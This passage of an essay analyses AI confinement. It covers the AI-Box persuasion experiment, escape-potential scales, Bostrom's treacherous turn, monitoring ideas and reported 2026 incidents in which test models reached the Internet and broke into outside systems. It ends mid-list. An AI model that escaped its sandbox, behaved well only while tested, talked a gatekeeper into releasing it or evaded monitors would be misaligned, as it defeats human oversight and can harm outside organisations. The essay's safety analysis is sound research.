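Neither player may reveal what happened in the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. He thought they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened.

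Keeping the transcripts secret protects readers from wrongly concluding that they couldn't be persuaded. An argument that persuaded McFadzean over four hours may look feeble to somebody who skims it later, but a different AI player might have chosen other arguments for that reader. Still, some readers would be right that the argument wouldn't have worked on them, and a transcript might show that it depended on something peculiar to the gatekeeper or the game. Without the transcripts, readers can't identify either case, and laboratories can't use the games to train their own gatekeepers.

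Michael Wiik, a subscriber to the Extropians list, objected that the AI player might lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on whether anyone broke the rules, and has to announce the release himself. This guards well against a cheating AI player, but less well against a gatekeeper who has some reason outside the game to say he let the AI out.

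*About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a LessWrong post by a user called Timwi, argues that the game shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message announcing a release. Timwi adds that the AI player is a real person who could threaten the gatekeeper's family, whereas a boxed AI can do nothing to anybody until it is out. In the comments, JGWeissman answered that the rules forbid such threats. Timwi replied that he couldn't be rationally convinced of anything that went on in the chat until he saw it. TheOtherDave then pointed out that a transcript might be fake too.

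That last reply is correct, but a transcript would help people check more than the players' honesty. Even someone who trusts both players may want to know whether the gatekeeper released the AI because he was convinced it was safe, or because he was tired after two hours and had only $10 to lose. A laboratory would respond differently to each, and the result alone doesn't show which reason applied.

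### Selection

Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. They were the right opponents for the claim he wanted to refute, but they are a poor guide to the gatekeepers a laboratory would employ, because it could choose cautious people, train them and dismiss any who failed a practice session.

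The published record is selective as well. Yudkowsky's rules page lists only the first two games because he never got around to adding the other three. A reader who relied on that page would count two releases in two games, but the full record is three in five.

Other people have played since then, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one such game. A surprising defeat makes a better story than two hours of refusals, so such reports could easily exaggerate how often gatekeepers fail. Yudkowsky recommended that players publicly announce each game and its stakes beforehand, which would largely solve the problem if everyone did it.

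Hal Finney, another subscriber to the Extropians list, doubted the first two gatekeepers' commitment. He wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box. He proposed that third parties question each gatekeeper publicly before the game and suggest reasons not to let the AI out. Yudkowsky found this "very interesting" and said he would suggest it next time.

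### Role-play

The gatekeeper knows he is talking to a person and that nothing terrible will happen if he gives in. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, suggested adding a fictional setting to give the gatekeeper a stronger motive to refuse. He worried that his own gaming group might let the AI out too easily, since they had just accepted a proposal in a game from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

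Yudkowsky asked him to label any such session as role-playing. He wrote that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas his experiment could legitimately have shown that the AI's side had none. This explains why he gave the gatekeeper the right to refuse for no reason. The experiment still involves make-believe, because the gatekeeper has to imagine the danger.

The rules also let the AI player decide what is true inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has supplied one, and he also reports the results of any test of it. Real keepers could test a cure in a laboratory that the AI doesn't control. In the experiment, the gatekeeper has to accept that the story contains a cure, but he doesn't have to care, and he can still say no. *About the AI-Box experiment* therefore overstates the AI player's power when it complains that he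 could simply announce that he has produced an irresistible argument and claim victory.

Other differences make the game harder for the AI. The player is only human and can offer only imaginary rewards, whereas an AI might have a real cure for the gatekeeper's sick child. A game also ends after a few hours, but a real gatekeeper comes back to work the next day. A gatekeeper with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in on any one day would have about a 22 per cent chance of giving in at some point over a year of 250 working days. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences, so the objection from role-play weakens the evidence without showing whether the games overstate or understate an AI's chance of getting out.

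*About the AI-Box experiment* also questions whether results from human players apply to a superhuman AI. People are much cleverer than cats, yet nobody expects a person to take over a cat's mind through a terminal designed for cats. Oscar Cunningham, a commenter, replied that this no longer mattered because Yudkowsky had shown that he could talk his way out, so something smarter almost certainly could too. The reply works for an AI that knows as much about people as Yudkowsky does, but not for one in Hales's bottle.

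### Two disclosures from the summer of 2026

Two AI companies have since described real cases in which their models crossed a boundary, and no gatekeeper let anything out in either case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models reached the Internet during tests that should have been sealed off and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes how models in a July test circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the Internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This was the evaluation that METR and Redwood Research investigated.

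| Event | Anthropic's disclosure | OpenAI's disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy leaves | No, according to Anthropic | OpenAI describes access to outside systems, not a copied model |
| The AI acts on outside systems from within | Yes | Yes |
| The keepers release it | No | No |
| Its permitted answers change the world as it wished | No | No |

Both cases are therefore examples of the second event. If escape means a program copying itself elsewhere, then arguably no AI escaped in either case, but that would probably not reassure the three organisations or Hugging Face.

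The first event may also be the wrong one to look for with AI agents. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions. The model itself presumably runs on other machines, so it was never in the sandbox. Keepers who watched only for a copy leaving the sandbox would see nothing unusual while the agent was attacking another company.

In OpenAI's account, agents that were supposed to work independently also communicated with one another through unauthorised channels, which fits none of the four events. Messages can pass between two sealed tests without anything reaching the outside world, but they still breach the isolation between tests that Babcock and colleagues required of a container.

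Both companies were slow to recognise what had happened. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't find it until late July, when OpenAI's first public statement prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. At OpenAI, an internal team saw some unauthorised Internet access in late May, during the training of new models, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't grasp its wider significance. Keepers can't overlook a release in this way, because they carry it out themselves. A jail that relies on noticing an escape needs someone to watch the records while the AI is running.

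### If the wall was never there

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without Internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner whose test environment it used. Anthropic stressed that its models had used an "open path", whereas OpenAI's had got through a barrier, and that none of its models had deliberately tried to escape.

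Suppose a prison governor sends a prisoner to find a ball and tells him that the yard is walled on every side. One side actually has no wall, and the prisoner walks into the street, still looking for the ball. People there face the same risk as if he had climbed a wall, but most of us wouldn't say he had broken out. His walk is also no evidence about how well prison walls work.

Whether this is a breach depends on what the boundary is. If it is a physical or software barrier, Anthropic's models did not breach it, because there was none. If it is a limit on what the AI may affect, it can exist without a barrier to enforce it, and the models crossed it. The second definition is better for deciding whether something went wrong, because under the first, nothing an AI did would count as a breach if its keepers had not built a barrier.

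Whether the models disobeyed anyone is less clear. Anthropic told them that they had no Internet access but set no limits on where they could search. That statement described their environment without ordering them to stay inside it, and a model that believed the description had no reason to think it needed such an order. Anthropic thought that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the Internet.

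This defence weakens once a model has evidence that the description is false. The oldest of the three models recognised that it had reached real systems and continued anyway. Anthropic says it did so because it assumed they were part of the challenge. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. A run can therefore begin as an honest mistake and end as something closer to an escape, even though the same barrier was missing throughout.

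Willison (2026) grouped the two companies' cases together, writing "It happened again!" on his blog the day Anthropic disclosed its own. Anthropic called the cases "quite different" and considered its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, though it conceded that the line between these isn't perfectly sharp. Willison was classifying the cases by their result and Anthropic by their cause. A company has an obvious interest in classifying by cause when the cause is a mistake in setting up a test. But the cause also matters for repairs, since OpenAI needed barriers that its agents couldn't get past, while Anthropic and its partner needed to check that they had a barrier.

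What counts as getting out also affects predictions about whether a jail would hold. Atkins's secure room would fail in the same way as in Anthropic's case if a technician left a network cable plugged in, however weak the AI was. If the jail means only its walls, Anthropic's case shouldn't be counted, because it never tested them. If the jail includes the people who build and check it, the case counts as a failure.

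## Which AI is confined, and for how long

Most arguments about AI jails depend on how capable the confined AI is, although a forgotten network cable would give an AI of any ability a way out of Atkins's secure room. "A developing AI" can mean a young seed AI far below human level, a system of roughly human ability that its makers are testing, or a superintelligence that its makers don't yet trust.

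An argument about one of these often fails for another:

| Argument | The AI it assumes | Why it may fail for a different AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge's prisoner sends its keepers advice that frees it | A mind that thinks a million times faster than they do | An AI that runs at human speed has no more time to plan than its keepers |
| Yudkowsky's AI player talks a gatekeeper into a release | A superhuman AI that converses fluently | A young seed AI may be unable to hold a conversation |
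| Omohundro's drives lead an AI to resist correction | A system that can rewrite itself | A program that can't change itself may never become so consistent |
| Chalmers's keepers observe their first AIs in reasonable safety | A system at or somewhat above human level | A superintelligence could work out what its observers hope to see |

In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) collected more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranged them in layers, like the defences of a nuclear power station. He thought together they would have a fairly high chance of holding a human-level AI but might not hold a superintelligence. He therefore wanted keepers to use them to stop the AI from becoming superintelligent.

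That aim makes sense only if the AI spends some time at an intermediate stage. Turchin used the name "Young AI" for a system that has begun to increase its own abilities but hasn't got far. It is already dangerous, but a box makes it vulnerable by limiting its computing power and time. To hide its progress, it also has to avoid the most effective ways of improving itself, because these would visibly change the computer's workload. Turchin complained that thought experiments about boxes usually ignore these limits. Yudkowsky's games, for example, begin with an AI that is already superintelligent but still confined.

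The claim that no jail can hold a superintelligence is an objection to jailing a seed AI only in a hard takeoff, where the seed AI becomes a superintelligence before anybody can step in.

### A scale of escape potential

A developer who wants to choose a suitable jail needs some way to classify the AI beforehand. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, offered a scale of "escape potential" with four levels:

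| Level | What the AI does | Example | Precautions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing that points to escape | Conventional software | Ordinary cybersecurity |
| 1 | Finds unexpected behaviour that technically achieves its goal but that nobody wants | Genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by mutation and selection | Close monitoring |
| 2 | Intentionally tries to hack its environment | Advanced reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards | Close monitoring, and security suited to a weak human adversary |
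| 3 | Has the ability and the drive to break through most security and containment | AGI | No network connection, and strict rules for dealing with it |

They wrote that at level 3 "indefinite confinement is impossible", although people could still get some benefit from a contained AGI. This follows almost directly from the definition of level 3, since an AI that can break through most containment, and wants to, will probably get out eventually. It is harder to know whether a particular AI belongs at level 3, and the scale gives no test for that.

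Level 3 also combines ability with drive, but an AI can have one without the other. The unambitious agent that Cohen and colleagues designed might become very capable without having any reason to leave its room. Another AI might be strongly motivated to leave but not know how. Neither fits level 3, and they need different precautions. Developers mostly have to be sure of the first AI's motives, while secure confinement is enough for the second.

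Williams and Yampolskiy tried their method on HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts to avoid disconnection. They rated its escape potential at 2. They admitted that this rating relied on hindsight, and that a fairer rating from before the voyage would be 0, because HAL's engineers had called it perfectly safe. But people need the rating before the voyage, and a rating based on the engineers' assurance adds no information to that assurance.

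They also gave a 0 to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that users soon manipulated into writing hate speech. Their reason was that Tay could only produce text, but that is a limit of Tay's channel. A superintelligence limited to the same channel might use text to persuade somebody to let it out.

The agents that got past OpenAI's barriers in July 2026 don't fit the scale well either. Level 2 is too low, because Williams and Yampolskiy saw "little risk of hostile escape" at that level, and these agents broke into another company. Level 3 seems too high, because getting out of one environment doesn't show that an agent could get out of most others. The gap between the levels mattered less in 2021, when Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that existing AIs either didn't try to escape or couldn't break out of simulations.

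Williams and Yampolskiy recommend the strictest precautions for any system that is at level 3 or "may reach" it. This rule is the most useful part of the scheme because developers don't have to wait for proof that a system is at level 3 before they act, although someone still has to judge which systems might reach it.

### The Mario player

*The AGI Containment Problem* describes an AI trained on *Super Mario Brothers* that shows how badly that judgement could go wrong. Its developers think they have built a game player. It starts by running and jumping, then finds faults in the game that give it otherwise impossible scores. It uses these faults to get out of the game and onto the computer that runs it, where it can get even higher scores. By then it has left two restricted environments and received an enormous reward each time. Depending on how the developers set up the computer, it might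 then discover humanity, the Internet, and "other games of Mario suffering from low scores".

The AI's goal stays the same throughout the story. During a single experiment, it moves from level 1 to level 2 on the escape-potential scale, and perhaps to level 3, while the developers keep treating it as a game-playing program. They had misjudged it even before the experiment began, because the story supposes a system as capable as one of the smartest humans. Babcock and colleagues thought this kind of mistake was plausible, because the first system with human-level general intelligence might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for a narrower range of tasks, and nobody would have prepared the right safeguards.

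The end of the story is less convincing than the beginning. An AI that has seen only Mario has no obvious way to recognise the Internet, and if it cares about its own score, it isn't clear why it would want to improve anyone else's. The early steps have real parallels. Williams and Yampolskiy cite a program, nowhere near human level, that in 2018 used a bug in a video game to raise its score instead of playing on.

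An AI's task is therefore a poor guide to the jail it needs. *The AGI Containment Problem* requires a container to stay secure even if the AGI inside is significantly more intelligent than its developers expected.

### Tests that may not be safe to run

Testing a system to find out its class, and so what kind of jail to build, may not be safe. Babcock and colleagues noted that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". To learn whether an AI can get out of a weak container, somebody has to put it in one, and if it can get out, they learn this too late.

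A test is less reliable if the AI knows about it. Babcock and colleagues expected such an AI to want to pass even if it lacked the property that the developers were testing for.

Turchin's way around the problem was to test only weaker AIs that can't increase their abilities too quickly. This makes the tests safer, but developers still have to guess how a stronger version would behave. Another way is to test the container without the AI. Babcock and colleagues suggested mock trials in which a security researcher takes the AGI's place and sees what they can do. OpenAI has since done something similar by telling AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training environments. The agents found some in almost every service that still had a link to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

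Trials like these resolve the circularity only if the testers are at least as good at finding weaknesses as the AI that the container will hold. People can probably stand in for a human-level AI quite well, particularly with help from existing agents, but nobody can stand in for a superintelligence.

### Training, testing, internal use and sale

An AI's confinement depends on its stage of development as well as its ability. A company trains a model, tests it, lets its own staff use it and then sells it, and the model can usually reach more of the world at each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Sandboxes are the main safeguard in research. The headings for internal deployment are about testing alignment and monitoring behaviour closely.

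OpenAI makes this change because staff want the model to do real work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model access to more of the Internet, to their workplace messages, to code and to the company's infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk, and says it then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

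Giving staff access to a model counts as a release if the term covers any decision by the keepers to loosen its confinement. But customers can't yet use the model, the public may not know that it exists, and newspapers will call it unreleased. Its developers are also still learning about it while staff use it for their work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built to work for long periods acted against its restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed, so the company withdrew the model until it had better safeguards.

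Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, from July 2026, gives another reason to treat internal use as a separate stage. Companies now use their models to write much of the code for later ones, so a model could affect its successors even if it is never released to customers. Internal use can also harm people outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the July incident to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers.

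Legislators have started to treat internal use much like deployment. According to Transformer, laws in California and New York require developers to review their safeguards before they deploy an advanced model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

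Company rules may apply to one stage and not the next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with "High" capability until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment. A company could follow such guidelines and still give the finished model a great deal of freedom when using it internally.

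### For ever, or for a limited number of questions

Wales and Feynman disagreed about whether a jail has to open at all. Keepers who never plan to open it don't have to decide whether the AI is safe, but they need a jail that lasts. If it has a one per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of a failure reaches about 10 per cent after ten years and 50 per cent after 69. Permanent confinement would work only if the yearly risk kept falling, but a seed AI keeps getting better at finding weaknesses.

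Turchin also expected any confinement to fail eventually, and concluded that people should use a full AGI only a limited number of times. He counted each answer or action by the AI as one "tick". If an oracle had a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic error on each question, its keepers could ask 1,000 questions with about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. With 10,000 questions, that chance would drop to 37 per cent. Turchin thought that solving a few hard problems, such as ageing, might take far fewer than a billion answers, so the safeguards wouldn't have to be perfect.

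His calculation suits an AI that makes honest mistakes at random. An AI looking for an opportunity would choose, from the 1,000 questions it is allowed, the one where a false answer helps it most. The limit helps more if the keepers also choose only questions where a false answer would do little damage.

Turchin suggested getting more from each use of the oracle by asking it to write a narrow program, such as one that searches for drugs, and then running only that program. But the program has to leave the jail to be useful, so the keepers would have to make sure it was as narrow as it looked. This is a smaller version of the difficulty in Christiano's cryptographic box.

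A fixed term needs a rule for what comes afterwards. Prisons release people when their sentences end, but it would be strange to release an AI on that basis, because ten years in a box don't improve its goals. Its keepers would have to destroy it, confine it for another term or find some other reason to release it.

### Until it is Friendly

The obvious ground for ending an AI's confinement is that the AI has turned out to be Friendly. OpenAI's current restriction on training also lasts until a condition is met, but the condition is different. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company restarted its most advanced training on 1 October 2026 without Internet access, and will continue this way until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI hasn't said which improvements would be enough. It based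 the decision on the state of alignment research, monitoring and Internet security. The last two are facts about the AI's surroundings, so the restriction could end without anyone learning more about the AI's goals.

Keepers who wait for a Friendly AI need to know what "Friendly" means. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article that the Singularity Institute also put on its website, defined it by the AI's actions. A later LessWrong post, *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, listed this definition alongside others by Yudkowsky, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. It also suggested a stricter meaning some of them seemed to have in mind.

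| A Friendly AI is one that ... | Proposed by | What the keepers would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| takes actions that are, on the whole, beneficial to people | *What is Friendly AI?* | That its actions do more good than harm, including those it hasn't taken yet |
| has the motivations its makers specified | Yudkowsky | That it has the goals they meant to give it |
| its makers designed to be of low risk | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | That it is unlikely to do serious harm |
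| has a stable, desirable utility function | Muehlhauser and Salamon | What it values, and that this won't change |
| wants what people would want if they had thought it through | The post's own suggestion | What people would want, and that the AI wants it too |

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the AI values it.

Suppose a confined AI spends ten years curing diseases and harms nobody, because it is waiting for its release so that it can take over. It has been Friendly for ten years if we judge it only by its actions, but it has never been Friendly if we judge it by its utility function. The keepers can see the cures, but they cannot observe anything they would need to apply the last two definitions.

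The low-risk definition has a different problem, because the risk depends on how the AI is confined. An AI may be low-risk because it can answer only "yes" or "no". Its keepers might then call it Friendly and let it out, which would remove the restriction that kept the risk low.

*Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* points out a slip of this kind in *Thinking inside the box*. Armstrong and his co-authors had argued that anyone who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI that needed no such restriction. That doesn't follow if "friendly" means low risk, since a harmless machine that only answers questions may be much easier to make than a harmless AI without that limit. The argument makes sense if the word refers to a safe utility function, because an AI that stays in its box because of what it values could probably do without the box. Armstrong replied in the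 comments that they had meant a utility function. "Low risk" reflected his view that the challenge was building a superintelligence that people could survive, and that the rest would be easy to add.

The term "Friendly AI" may not apply to a young seed AI. *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary of Yudkowsky's book on the Alignment Forum, restricts the term to systems that can at least make plans about the real world in pursuit of goals. *Friendly artificial intelligence*, a LessWrong entry, argues that some AGIs are neither Friendly nor Unfriendly because they are too weak to count as superintelligences. On that view, a human-level AI held "until it is Friendly" would have to become a superintelligence inside the jail before it could meet that condition.

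The strictest definition might be impossible to satisfy. Muehlhauser worried that a superintelligence might benefit people only if somebody worked out what human values would become after reflection, and that people might never make sense of that idea. If so, an AI that could be released only if it were Friendly would stay confined permanently.

### The treacherous turn

Even with an agreed definition, the people confining an AI need evidence, and Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that good behaviour in a sandbox is weak evidence of good behaviour outside it. In the main passage, quoted by Muehlhauser (2021) in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, he called behaving nicely in the box "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike", meaning that it helps either kind get what it wants. An unfriendly AI that is intelligent enough will see this and behave well until it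 is out. Bostrom called its later change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

He imagined people learning over many years that smarter systems have fewer accidents. A team then puts a seed AI in a sandbox, where it behaves cooperatively. After a few more adjustments, the results are as good as they could be, so the team releases the AI, with disastrous consequences. Everyone had reasoned sensibly from experience, but no earlier system had been clever enough to see that pretending to be cooperative would benefit it.

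How much the keepers learn from good behaviour therefore depends on the AI's class. Feynman's keepers learned almost nothing from good visits, because nearly any hostile AI would have been patient enough to behave well. But if the AI is so weak that only five per cent of hostile ones would behave well, and the keepers began by thinking a Friendly AI and a hostile one equally likely, a good record raises the chance of a Friendly one from 50 to 95 per cent. The keepers of a weak AI can learn a lot from watching it, but they have to start again with each improved version, and they learn less from good behaviour as the AI gets stronger.

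An AI that cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong may not have been lying. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, gives two reasons why an AI might do this. It may pretend to be friendly, as Bostrom described, because its operators could still shut it down or change its goals. Or trading with people may be the best way for it to get what it wants until it is strong enough to simply take it. Keepers who could read every thought of the second kind of AI while it was weak might find no deception, because it would not yet have had any reason to consider ending its cooperation.

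A system doesn't need much intelligence to behave differently when it is being tested. Muehlhauser gives the example of simulated organisms that did this when researchers tested them. Selection had favoured organisms that passed the test without having the property the researchers wanted, even though the organisms had no plan to deceive anyone.

Turchin, developing a remark by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, pointed out that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them. The decision should therefore be visible, perhaps for only a thousandth of a second, and a monitor that detected it could shut the AI down. This might work for an AI that reasons in explicit steps, but it would miss one like the simulated organisms, which never decided to hide anything.

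Bostrom's argument applies only to an AI that suspects a test and has something to gain by passing. If it applied to every AI, nobody could ever trust one on the basis of its record. Keepers can try to stop an AI from suspecting a test. OpenAI's September guidelines, according to The Indian Express, advise developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds for blocking them. If an AI can't distinguish a test from ordinary work, its conduct in the test is much stronger evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Keepers would still find it hard to be sure of this with a superintelligence, which could treat everything as a possible test.

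### What else could justify a release

Babcock and colleagues partly answer Bostrom by treating containment as a tool for testing. Even a year of good behaviour can't show that an AI is safe, so keepers who use containment this way look for bad behaviour instead. A single clear failure can show that an AI is unsafe, because a hostile AI has every reason to avoid one and a Friendly AI wouldn't fake one. This makes the jail worth having even if nobody ever releases an AI because of how it behaved there.

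This works for as long as the testing goes on. It doesn't tell the keepers when to stop, and repairs can make the problem worse. If they adjust the AI each time it fails until it finally passes, they may have removed the fault, or they may have selected an AI that hides it. To tell these apart, they need evidence that doesn't come from watching what the AI does:

- **A proof about its design.** Mathematicians might prove that an AI of a certain design will keep certain goals. Turchin thought that even this would leave some doubt, because somebody would have to show that the proof was correct and that it described the real machine.
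- **Its internal activity.** Researchers can look for signs of a hidden aim inside the system, and OpenAI's monitoring already includes "activation probes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, which pick out patterns in a model's internal activity.
- **How its makers trained it.** If they can show that they never rewarded the AI for cheating, they have some reason to expect that it didn't learn to cheat. OpenAI wants to combine such evidence in "safety cases", structured arguments of the kind that engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants, but calls these an aspiration for now.
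- **What happens if they are wrong.** Keepers can accept weaker evidence about the AI when they can undo the release.

The last kind of evidence is the easiest to get, and it supports releasing an AI in small steps. OpenAI restored only limited access to its long-running model and kept monitoring it. According to IT之家, the company can also stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough for many accidents with a system that works at about human speed, but much too slow for one that thinks far faster than people, like Vinge's prisoner.

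## Why unclear terms leave the safety question unanswered

A proof about an AI's design, or a look at its internal activity, can justify a release only if the keepers know what claim the evidence supports. "The jail is safe" is too short to be that claim. In full it would read:

*For every system in class A, inside boundary B with channels C, for time T, the probability of event E is at most p.*

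Someone who leaves any of the six letters open has said nothing true or false, just as "*x* + 3 = 7" is neither until somebody gives *x* a value. Suppose a laboratory fills in all six. It claims that if it locks any AI of about human ability in a certain room and limits it to 20 yes-or-no answers over one day, there is at most a one-in-100 chance that a copy gets out. This may well be true. Each row below changes one term and leaves the other five alone:

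| Term | The laboratory's claim | The change | Why the claim may now be false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A*, the class of system | AIs of about human ability | Superintelligences | They may find faults in the room that no person would |
| *B*, the boundary | The walls of the room | The edge of the AI's own computer | A copy on a second computer in the room now counts as out |
| *C*, the channels | 20 yes-or-no answers | A network connection | A copy can travel over it |
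| *T*, the time | One day | Fifty years | The AI has longer to find a fault, and the keepers have longer to make a mistake |
| *E*, the event | A copy gets out | Somebody comes to harm by acting on an answer | One false answer about a medicine could do this |
| *p*, the limit on risk | One in 100 | One in a million | A room with a risk of one in 1,000 meets the old limit but not the new one |

In conversation, people fill these gaps from context and rarely notice. Two people can both be right when one calls the room safe because copies of the AI can't get out and the other calls it dangerous because the AI can still give false answers.

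The word "every" matters too. Suppose developers build 100 AIs of the same class, and the room is certain to hold 99 of them and certain not to hold the other. The laboratory could truthfully say that a randomly chosen AI has a one per cent chance of getting out, but its claim about every AI in the class is false, because one of them is certain to get out.

Filling in the letters makes the claim definite but doesn't show that it is true. If a jail goes through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials support a *p* of one in 100, but supporting a *p* of one in a million takes about three million. Even then, the trials are good evidence only if the AI behaves in them as it would later, and Bostrom's treacherous turn gives reason to doubt that it would.

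### A visitor leaves with a drug formula

In Feynman's story, a pharmacologist brought out the formula for a pill. Adding a few facts to the story shows how much the verdict depends on the words.

The keepers of a confined AI let a pharmacologist exchange text with it for an hour and take away her notes, which contain the formula for a new drug. A company makes the drug, and it cures the disease it was meant for. Some years later, doctors find that it damages the kidneys of one patient in 100. The keepers would never have approved it had they known, and nobody can tell whether the AI foresaw the damage.

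| Sense of "jail" | Did it hold? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine with no means of communication (Dan) | No | It sent out text |
| A bottle that keeps out experience of the world (Hales) | No | The visitor's questions told the AI about people and their illnesses |
| A holding place until release (Feynman) | Yes | The AI is still inside, though more people now want it out |
| Confinement (Lampson) | Yes | The information went only to the person using the program |
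| AI confinement (Yampolskiy) | Yes | The keepers authorised the exchange |
| A jail in everyday software | Yes | The AI didn't touch any files or programs outside |
| Containment (Barrett and Baum) | Yes | The AI is no closer to dominating the world |
| Containment (Babcock and colleagues) | Unknown | It failed if the AI manipulated the visitor |
| Boxing an "unaligned" AI (LessWrong) | Unknown | The drug did harm, but the definition applies only if the AI is unaligned |

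| Sense of "escape" | Did the AI escape? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy leaves | No | The visitor took only a formula |
| The AI acts on outside systems from within | No | It had no link to any |
| The keepers release it | No | They didn't loosen the confinement |
| Its permitted answers change the world as it wished | Unknown | It did if it chose the formula for an effect that the keepers would have refused |

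People who accept every fact in the story can still say that the jail held, that it failed, or that nobody knows. Learning what the AI had foreseen would help resolve only the "unknown" rows. Changing what the keepers had authorised, however, can reverse a verdict. If they had authorised questions only about existing drugs, the same conversation would have broken Yampolskiy's confinement, even though the patients would be no worse off than in the original story.

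The choice of definition also affects statistics. If a laboratory held 100 visits like this one, its jail's reported failure rate would be zero under Lampson's definition and 100 per cent under Hales's.

Defining the event in numbers removes some of the doubt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If 50,000 patients take the drug, about 500 suffer kidney damage, which is below the threshold. If a million take it, about 10,000 do, and the harm is severe if the damage counts as grave, even though the AI gave the same answer in both cases. Severe harm is OpenAI's highest category, and the company says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

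Barrett and Baum, by contrast, defined containment failure but stayed "intentionally mute" on what counts as a major global catastrophe, because they considered that a difficult moral question. Their only position on it, for the purposes of the paper, was that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. In their fault tree, a catastrophe can happen only if six conditions all hold. Containment failure is one of them. Others include the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe and the failure to deter it from using its power.

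The model can leave "catastrophe" open because it contains no probabilities, only events that either happen or don't. Anyone who adds probabilities has to choose which event to estimate. Suppose containment has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and the other five conditions all hold in one in ten of those failures. Then the chance of a catastrophe is five per cent. Two people could read the same diagram and report risks that differ by a factor of ten, only because one means failed containment and the other means catastrophe.

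### How a small risk adds up

People often state the risk of an AI jail for one answer or one test without saying how many there will be. If each answer independently carried a 0.1 per cent chance of harm (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of *n* answers does harm would be 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 2 per cent for 20 answers and 63 per cent for 1,000. A jail can therefore be 99.9 per cent safe for each answer and still probably do harm if it gives enough of them.

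Turchin's limit on how often people should use an AGI is based on the same arithmetic. With these figures, keepers can allow 51 answers if they accept a total risk of five per cent, but only ten if they accept one per cent.

The word "independently" does a good deal of work here. The same 0.1 per cent for each answer can come from quite different causes:

| Why an answer might do harm | Chance of harm in 20 answers | Chance of harm in 1,000 answers |
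| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI makes honest mistakes at random | 2% | 63% |
| There is a 0.1% chance that the AI has a fault which makes all its answers harmful | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The AI will give exactly one harmful answer, at a random point among the 1,000 | 2% | 100% |

Keepers who know the risk of a single answer can't work out the risk of 1,000 answers unless they also know why answers go wrong. An AI that makes honest mistakes and one that gives a single harmful answer look almost the same over the first 20 answers, so a short trial would hardly help tell them apart.

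### Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute

Chalmers, who proposed the leakproof simulation, also worked out a way to tell whether a dispute is only about words. His paper *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing from its front to its side and then its back. Once everyone has said which meaning they intend, they have nothing left to argue about.

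Chalmers's test has three steps:

1. Bar the disputed word.
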